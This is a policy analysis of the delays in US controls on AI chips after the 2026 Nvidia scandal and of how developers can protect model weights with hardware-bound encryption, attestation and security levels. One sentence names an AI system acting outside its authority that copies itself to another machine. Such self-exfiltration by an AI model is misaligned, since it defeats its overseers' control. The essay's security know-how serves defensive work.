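By the summer of 2026 a committee had approved the Act unanimously and it was on its way into the Senate's defence bill, so the Nvidia scandal that autumn cannot explain how it got that far. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) recount the scandal in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. On 29 October the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials believed Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was a Chinese intelligence asset. Jensen Huang admitted an affair with her on 8 November and resigned on 12 November. Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump lobbied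 it. Jensen Huang says he does not believe she was a spy, and Beijing calls the allegation unfounded.

Nvidia made its software compulsory for foreign neoclouds a week after Jensen Huang's return, the day before the House began questioning him in private. He spoke in public on 3 December, telling the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In 2025 he had said there was no evidence of any diversion. He still maintained that Nvidia had never knowingly broken the rules, and said the smuggling happened far down the supply chain, with "our customers' customers' customer". If he is right about where it happens, checks on Nvidia's direct buyers will always miss some of it, which is a good reason to have a check that travels with the chip.

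The scandal probably mattered most in the final negotiations, the stage at which Nvidia's lobbying had succeeded the year before. Republican leaders who had said little when the White House loosened chip exports were now calling for restrictions. But the November elections may also explain their shift. Democrats won control of both chambers from January 2027, and The Business Times suggests that this gave Republican leaders a reason to settle the terms while they could still write them. Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming Democratic speaker, already supported the measures.

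Trump also looked likely to sign. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected him to accept the chip measures because he wanted the military spending in the same bill, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, estimated a chance of up to 65 per cent that at least a couple of the measures would pass. Marketplace published his estimate on the day Scott gave the final approval, so it may have been out of date within hours.

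As with Starlink, a control was ready, officials had known about the problem for years, and an embarrassing event made further delay hard to defend. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, put part of the blame for the delay on Washington. In her opening statement, reproduced in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), she asked why the government had let Huang put national security at risk for years.

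### The lag so far

Reporting and disabling need separate clocks. The table measures both from the earliest defensible recognition date and from the better one.

| Event | Date | From October 2022 | From October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government ties some export approvals to location checks, then drops the rule | January 2025 | 2.3 years | 1.2 years |
| Nvidia's reporting software goes on general release | May 2026 | 3.6 years | 2.6 years |
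| Nvidia announces that foreign neoclouds must use it | November 2026 | 4.1 years | 3.1 years |
| Commerce issues its final rule, if the Act passes in December 2026 and the department meets its deadline | December 2027 | 5.2 years | 4.2 years |
| A binding decision to require a lock | None by 4 December 2026 | More than 4.1 years | More than 3.1 years |

The decision lag for reporting depends on whose decision counts. Nvidia's announcement ended the lag for one group of its own customers after about three years, using the better date. For a government mandate, the fair comparison is with drone identification, where the lag is measured to the regulator's final rule, not to Congress's request for one. By that measure, the AI chip lag will be at least 4.2 years, close to the four and a half years for drones. It could easily be longer, because the drone regulator needed all of that time to turn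 an instruction into a rule, and the Act gives the Commerce Department only one year.

Deployment of reporting has already begun, as it had for the PC security chip and the relocation detector before either became compulsory, so the remaining stages should be shorter. Auditors need no new hardware, and customers can install Nvidia's software on the chip generations it supports.

For disabling, none of the stages has begun. Foster says he will introduce his licensing bill in 2027. If he did so in January and it took as long as the Chip Security Act has taken, it would become law around August 2028, 4.8 years after the better recognition date. It might go faster, because the first bill has made many members of Congress familiar with the subject. But the objection about off switches would apply fully to this bill, and Nvidia could no longer point to software that already did what the law required.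 Engineers would still have to build the lock after the bill passed, unless manufacturers had started before the vote.

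## Model weights: binding a copyable file to approved hardware

A licensing law like the one Foster has promised could stop an unlicensed chip from working, but it would not stop someone from copying a developer's model and running it on a chip without a lock. To reduce that risk, a developer can encrypt the model's weights so that only approved hardware can decrypt them. Companies were selling much of the necessary technology by 2025. Developers have a commercial reason to use it, but there is little public evidence that they have done so for their best models.

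### What a thief gains

A government can discover that a nuclear weapon or a crate of chips is missing by counting its stock, but a developer may not notice the theft of model weights, because a thief who copies the file leaves the original in place. Nobody can recall the copy, and the thief can make more at almost no cost.

Running a stolen model is also far cheaper than training one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites a reported cost of $78 million to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and less than $0.005 to generate a thousand tokens, the word fragments that make up a model's input and output. For $78 million, a thief with the weights could generate more than 15 trillion tokens.

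A thief would need relatively few chips to run a stolen model. RAND put the size of the largest models at terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte model would fit on 13 of them, plus a few more for working data. A lock that covered nine-tenths of the world's AI computing power would still leave millions of H100-equivalents unlocked. Chip locks could limit how many people a thief served with a stolen model, but they could not stop the thief from running it.

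The coverage stage for weights ends only when the developer has protected every copy, including backups and the ones researchers use. Nine-tenths coverage is not enough, because a thief can take the one copy in ten that isn't encrypted.

Weights are still easier to protect than a developer's other secrets. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that an employee can give away a valuable training method in a brief conversation. But nobody can memorise terabytes of weights, and most people who work with a model never need to read them directly.

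### Guarding the file

Most measures for protecting weights are access controls, such as passwords, guards and approval procedures. They make the file harder to reach but do not protect a readable copy once someone has taken it. Encryption tied to hardware still protects a stolen copy, because a machine that cannot get the key cannot use the weights.

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic announced stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), with its Claude Opus 4 model (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* describes more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. For example, two people must authorise access to the weights, and staff computers run only approved programs. The announcement mentions no control that ties the weights to particular chips.

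One of the measures is Anthropic's limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the files are large, the limit slows theft and gives the security team much longer to notice it. If the weights take up two terabytes, a thief could copy them in about 27 minutes over an unrestricted connection of 10 gigabits a second, but would need 23 days at one megabyte a second. Anthropic called its first limits preliminary and expected to lower them over time.

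An attacker who takes over the software that enforces a rate limit might be able to remove the limit. RAND therefore recommended limits enforced by hardware for models that need protection from states. The experts it consulted disagreed sharply about rate limits. Some thought them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they would not stop theft and would badly hamper legitimate work.

### From encrypted file to running model

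Hardware binding combines encryption with attestation, the signed statement in which a chip identifies itself and its software. It works in five steps:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and keeps the key on a separate key server. Until the file reaches approved hardware, it is only "a cryptographic payload", as Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* puts it.
2. A machine in the data centre starts a trusted execution environment (TEE), the protected area that its operator cannot read. The hardware measures the firmware and programs loaded there and signs the result.
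3. A verification service checks the signature and compares the measurements with an approved list. Nvidia's service checks the GPU and the server's main processor together.
4. If everything matches, the key server sends the key over an encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE. If anything differs, it withholds the key.
5. The TEE decrypts the weights and runs the model. The machine's operator sees only encrypted data going in and out.

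NVIDIA, which sells the hardware, says the check typically happens once, when the system starts, and so adds no delay to individual requests. This claim excludes any time spent encrypting data as it moves between chips.

That movement needs protection because the GPU is a separate device from the main processor. The program that runs the model starts on the main processor and handles the weights in readable form there, so both devices need a TEE, with an encrypted link between them. The H100 was the first GPU to support this kind of protected computing, according to Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025).

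A simpler arrangement would send the key only to the AI chip. The rest of the server would pass along encrypted data without being able to read it. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a paper by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, describes both designs. It also describes a third, for AI chips with no protection of their own, which extends the main processor's TEE to cover the chip.

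For now, a useful model has to have its weights in readable form somewhere, and their security depends on the chip around them. Homomorphic encryption, a method of calculating with data while it stays encrypted, could remove the need to decrypt the weights, but it is too slow. *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper on private AI services, cites a system of this kind that produces about 0.2 tokens a second, or nine words a minute.

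Under RAND's conditions for relying on that chip, the TEE must resist physical attack, the key must be generated and stored inside it, and auditors must have checked that the approved program does not leak the weights. The H100 does not meet the first condition, so it protects the weights much better against a cloud company's remote administrator than against a government that has seized the building.

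### What binding leaves open

Hardware binding would defeat someone who stole an encrypted backup, or a cloud employee who tried to read the weights from a server's memory. It does nothing against a customer who gets the model to help with a crime, because that customer uses the authorised service. Developers have to rely on filters, monitoring and the model's refusals to prevent such misuse.

Customers can also copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. They ask it many questions and train another model on the answers, a technique called distillation. RAND's suggested defences include limiting how many requests one account can make. An attacker can open many accounts, so the limit makes copying slower and more expensive but not impossible.

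Insiders are another weak point. An employee who controls the list of approved programs could add one that writes out the decrypted weights, and the key server would accept it. Two-person approval and outside audits reduce this risk, so the hardware lock still depends on guards and rules, as nuclear locks did.

For its highest security level, RAND recommended having no alternative way to recover keys. This gives thieves one less way to get a key, but if an accident destroyed the last key, the developer could no longer decrypt the model.

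Using several kinds of chip makes protection uneven. In late 2025 Anthropic was training and running its models on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a newsletter article by elsiejang1, reports that Google's chips did not yet support this kind of protection and argues that weights are only as secure as the least secure chip they run on. A developer that encrypted its weights on Nvidia chips but left them readable on others would gain little security.

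Binding could make it harder for an AI system acting outside its authority to copy itself to another machine, but would not limit what the system did on its approved hardware.

### Dating the risk

Weights leaked before any leading developer had published a plan to prevent leaks. In March 2023 someone posted Meta's LLaMA model online after the company had given it to selected researchers. RAND considers the leak of one of the most capable models of its time irreversible, and says a model from the French company Mistral, leaked in January 2024, was arguably a second case. Both companies had given outsiders readable copies. With hardware binding, those outsiders could have run the models without being able to post them.

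In July 2023, seven American AI companies promised the White House to invest in protecting unreleased model weights. Because these companies could build the protection themselves, recognition of the risk dates from July 2023 at the latest. That September, Anthropic published a policy requiring stronger security for more capable models.

An interim report that RAND released later in 2023 counts as an outside warning. Sella Nevo, one of its authors, thought it plausible that models would be very important to national security within two years, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*.

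### RAND's five security levels

RAND's final report of 2024 drew on interviews with about 30 experts and gave the industry a scale that it still uses:

| Level | Attackers the system should withstand | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multi-factor log-ins |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | A few monitored systems hold all copies of the weights |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
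| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | TEEs and hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for stored weights |

The top levels require several independent layers of security because some defences are expected to fail. SL3 requires two layers, SL4 four and SL5 eight. The experts largely agreed on the first two levels but not on the highest ones. Some thought SL3 would be enough against anyone, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top state that had made the theft a priority.

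They did agree overwhelmingly that the next step was confidential computing, which uses TEEs to protect data while a machine processes it. In mid-2024 RAND judged confidential computing feasible in the near term but not ready for production. RAND also said SL5 was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

No company met SL3 in September 2024, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). Some weights were still on researchers' laptops in 2025, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI. An encrypted server elsewhere would not fix this lapse in ordinary access control.

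Security had probably improved by 2026, at least at some companies, but *After Mythos*, an IAPS policy paper from that year, found that most leading developers were still vulnerable to highly capable states and criminals. Anthropic describes its weights as highly protected against most attackers. Both assessments can be true, because a company can stop most attackers and still be vulnerable to the most capable ones.

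### From published designs to 2026 goals

The Biden administration's export rule of January 2025 also covered models. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, it would have required certain foreign data centres running controlled models to have extensive security from 2026. The Trump administration decided not to enforce the rule, which left developers to set their own timetables.

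Pattern Labs and Anthropic published their design principles in June 2025. Anthropic's accompanying announcement, *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, described technology the company was "researching and building" and gave weight security as one of two main reasons for the work. The design covers only inference, the running of a finished model, but weights also need protection during training, when many chips exchange them continually.

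In 2026, Anthropic began publishing security goals with target dates. It describes them in its policy as "not hard commitments", but promises to grade itself against them in public. The main goal is to complete most of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. Anthropic does not publish the list, to avoid helping attackers.

Anthropic also had a more ambitious project to test how it could work under extreme security. In May 2026 it moved the project's deadline from 15 May to 30 September so that staff could work on the general improvements first. It also said it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years.

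By 19 October Anthropic had built prototype environments and run work in them to measure the loss of productivity. It had not concentrated on the physical security they would need. It said it planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future", which sounds more hopeful than its view in May, but it gave no date.

Anthropic also built a system that checks whether an answer came from a particular set of weights. The check could reveal that someone had tampered with a model or swapped it for another, but it cannot stop a stolen copy from running, so it is a reporting mechanism rather than a use control.

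| Event | Date | Time since July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| RAND recommends confidential computing for weights | Mid-2024 | About 1 year |
| Anthropic activates its ASL-3 protections | May 2025 | 1.8 years |
| Pattern Labs and Anthropic publish design principles | June 2025 | 1.9 years |
| Anthropic reports prototypes of isolated environments | October 2026 | 3.2 years |
| Anthropic's target for most of its security improvements | July 2027 | 3.9 years |
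| Public decision by Anthropic to bind all its weights to hardware | None by 4 December 2026 | More than 3.3 years |

The last row may overstate the delay, because Anthropic could have made the decision privately. Companies keep details of their defences secret for good reason, and Anthropic gives employees a fuller version of its goals than it publishes.

### Evidence of production use

Some companies already run models inside TEEs for customers. Cohere, a Canadian developer, sells one such service, Model Vault Encrypted. According to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, the service runs models in a protected virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the cloud operator cannot read, and relies on an outside service for attestation. The technology has therefore advanced since RAND described it in 2024.

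*OpenPcc* reports that Google, Anthropic and Apple have also produced designs based on TEEs, and that outsiders find it difficult to verify Google's assurances. A service that uses a TEE does not necessarily bind its weights to hardware, because the TEE can keep customers' data private while the developer still holds readable copies of the weights elsewhere.

Further adoption looks likely. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a LessWrong post, puts the chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch private services of this kind by mid-2027 at about 70 per cent, though this is one writer's judgement. The main motive would be customers' privacy, but a developer that has built TEEs to keep prompts secret could also protect its weights by decrypting them there.

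The largest models are harder to protect because they need many chips at once. In April 2025, protected computing did not yet work across multiple GPUs, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would support this. O'Gara and colleagues note that encrypting the connections between chips could also protect weights during training. A developer can add chips with these protections as it expands, and at current growth rates the new chips would provide most of its computing power within about two years.

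### How long until a state attacker would fail

Published estimates of the time needed to reach SL5 range from about two to five years, and none is based on a detailed engineering schedule. A summary of *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, an undated forum post that puts most developers at SL2 or SL3, gives an estimate of five years of research and development.

The SL5 Task Force, a project to write standards for the highest security level, wants leading developers protected against attacks by states sooner, by 2028, according to *Lisa Thiergart*, the Foresight Institute's profile of the project's senior director. More than 50 people are taking part, including decision-makers at AI companies, chip suppliers and data-centre operators, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. That range matters because no developer controls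 the whole system. But the task force has no power to make a company meet the 2028 goal.

Government help could shorten the work. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national programme to reach that level and argues that AI models will increasingly help less well-funded attackers. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company report of the same name, identifies offensive cyber capability as the biggest reason for the report's changes, including those to its appendix on the security of weights. If attackers improve while developers build, a system designed for the threat of 2026 may be too weak by 2028.

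Hardware binding alone would probably take as long as developing the tamper protection that chip proposals need. CNAS's estimate of 18 months to four years for that work applies here too, because RAND's conditions require a trusted execution environment (TEE) that withstands physical attack. Developers can encrypt their weights before then, because chips already on sale can protect against remote attackers and dishonest administrators, who are more common than teams with laboratory equipment inside a data centre.

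### Weights that never leave in readable form

With confidential inference, a developer usually has readable weights and encrypts them before sending them out. The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, the sealed enclosure with a second processor, could remove the stage when the weights are exposed. The second processor would ensure that a model trained on the chip was encrypted before it left the enclosure, possibly so that only certain other enclosures could decrypt it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest something similar for dangerous models, so that even the developer could never read the weights directly.

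Binding model weights to approved hardware could let a government host a foreign model that it could use but not copy. The developer could require certain safeguards to run with the model, and the host's questions would stay private. The arrangement resembles locked American weapons at allied bases, except that the host could use the model every day without asking for a code. It depends on an enclosure that can resist the host government, and none is ready.

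A different approach is to build the model into the chip. In February 2026 Taalas, a start-up in Toronto, presented a chip with one of Meta's small Llama models wired into its circuits. Taalas did this to make the model faster and cheaper to run, since the chip does not fetch weights from separate memory. The design also leaves no file of weights on the server for a remote attacker to copy.

That protection has limits. The chip's designers and the factory that makes it still need the weights as a file. A laboratory might be able to read the weights from the circuits with a microscope. Anyone who steals the chip gets a working model, unless the chip also requires an operating licence. In this case there were no secret weights to protect, because Meta had already published the model.

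The chip cannot switch to a newer model either. Taalas said it could turn a new model into a chip in about two months. That is fast for hardware but slow for a developer that updates its models often, so the approach is better suited to models that will stay in use for a long time.

### Who benefits and who pays

Model developers have more reason to accept encrypted weights than chip makers have to accept locks on exported chips. Chip locks mainly serve the government that wants them, while the manufacturer risks losing customers. Encrypting weights protects the developer's investment and lets it sell models to customers who want to run them in their own buildings. Apple's phone lock similarly benefits the company that builds it.

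The people who would have to use the control may still resist it. A TEE switches off tools that engineers use to inspect a running program, since a thief could use them to read the weights. Researchers also change and test models constantly, and each approval or extra security layer slows them down. RAND's experts disagreed about whether developers had to limit access to a few dozen people at most. Better software interfaces could help by letting researchers run experiments without reading the weights.

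Developers also suffer only part of the harm from a theft. If a hostile state used stolen weights for cyberattacks, the victims would include people who were never the developer's customers. A company that considered only its own losses would therefore spend too little on security. Anthropic has proposed a partial remedy, a legal framework that would treat the theft of a powerful model's weights as a critical safety incident (Anthropic (2026)). A duty to report thefts would make them harder to hide, but it would not require developers to lock the weights in any particular way.

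### Published weights

Some developers publish their weights, which lets anyone run, study and modify the model. RAND observed that securing particular copies then has no value. The developer can still encrypt later models, but it cannot recall the published one. Kennedy could have locks fitted to weapons already in Europe because the American government knew where they were and had custody of them, whereas nobody has a list of everyone who has downloaded a published model.

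There are also security arguments for publishing models. Customers of a hosted service have to trust the provider with their data, whereas they can run a published model on their own machines. If trustworthy developers published no models, people who wanted to run one locally would have to use less trustworthy sources, whose models might contain hidden malicious behaviour. In the working draft *AI security policy*, ekr (2026) therefore considers it critical to have both hosted and published models from trusted providers.

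Hardware binding offers a compromise for some of these users. A hospital could run an encrypted model on its own approved server, keeping patients' records in the building while the developer kept control of the weights. Binding would not satisfy a researcher who wants to examine or change the weights, or a customer who fears that the developer might stop releasing the key.
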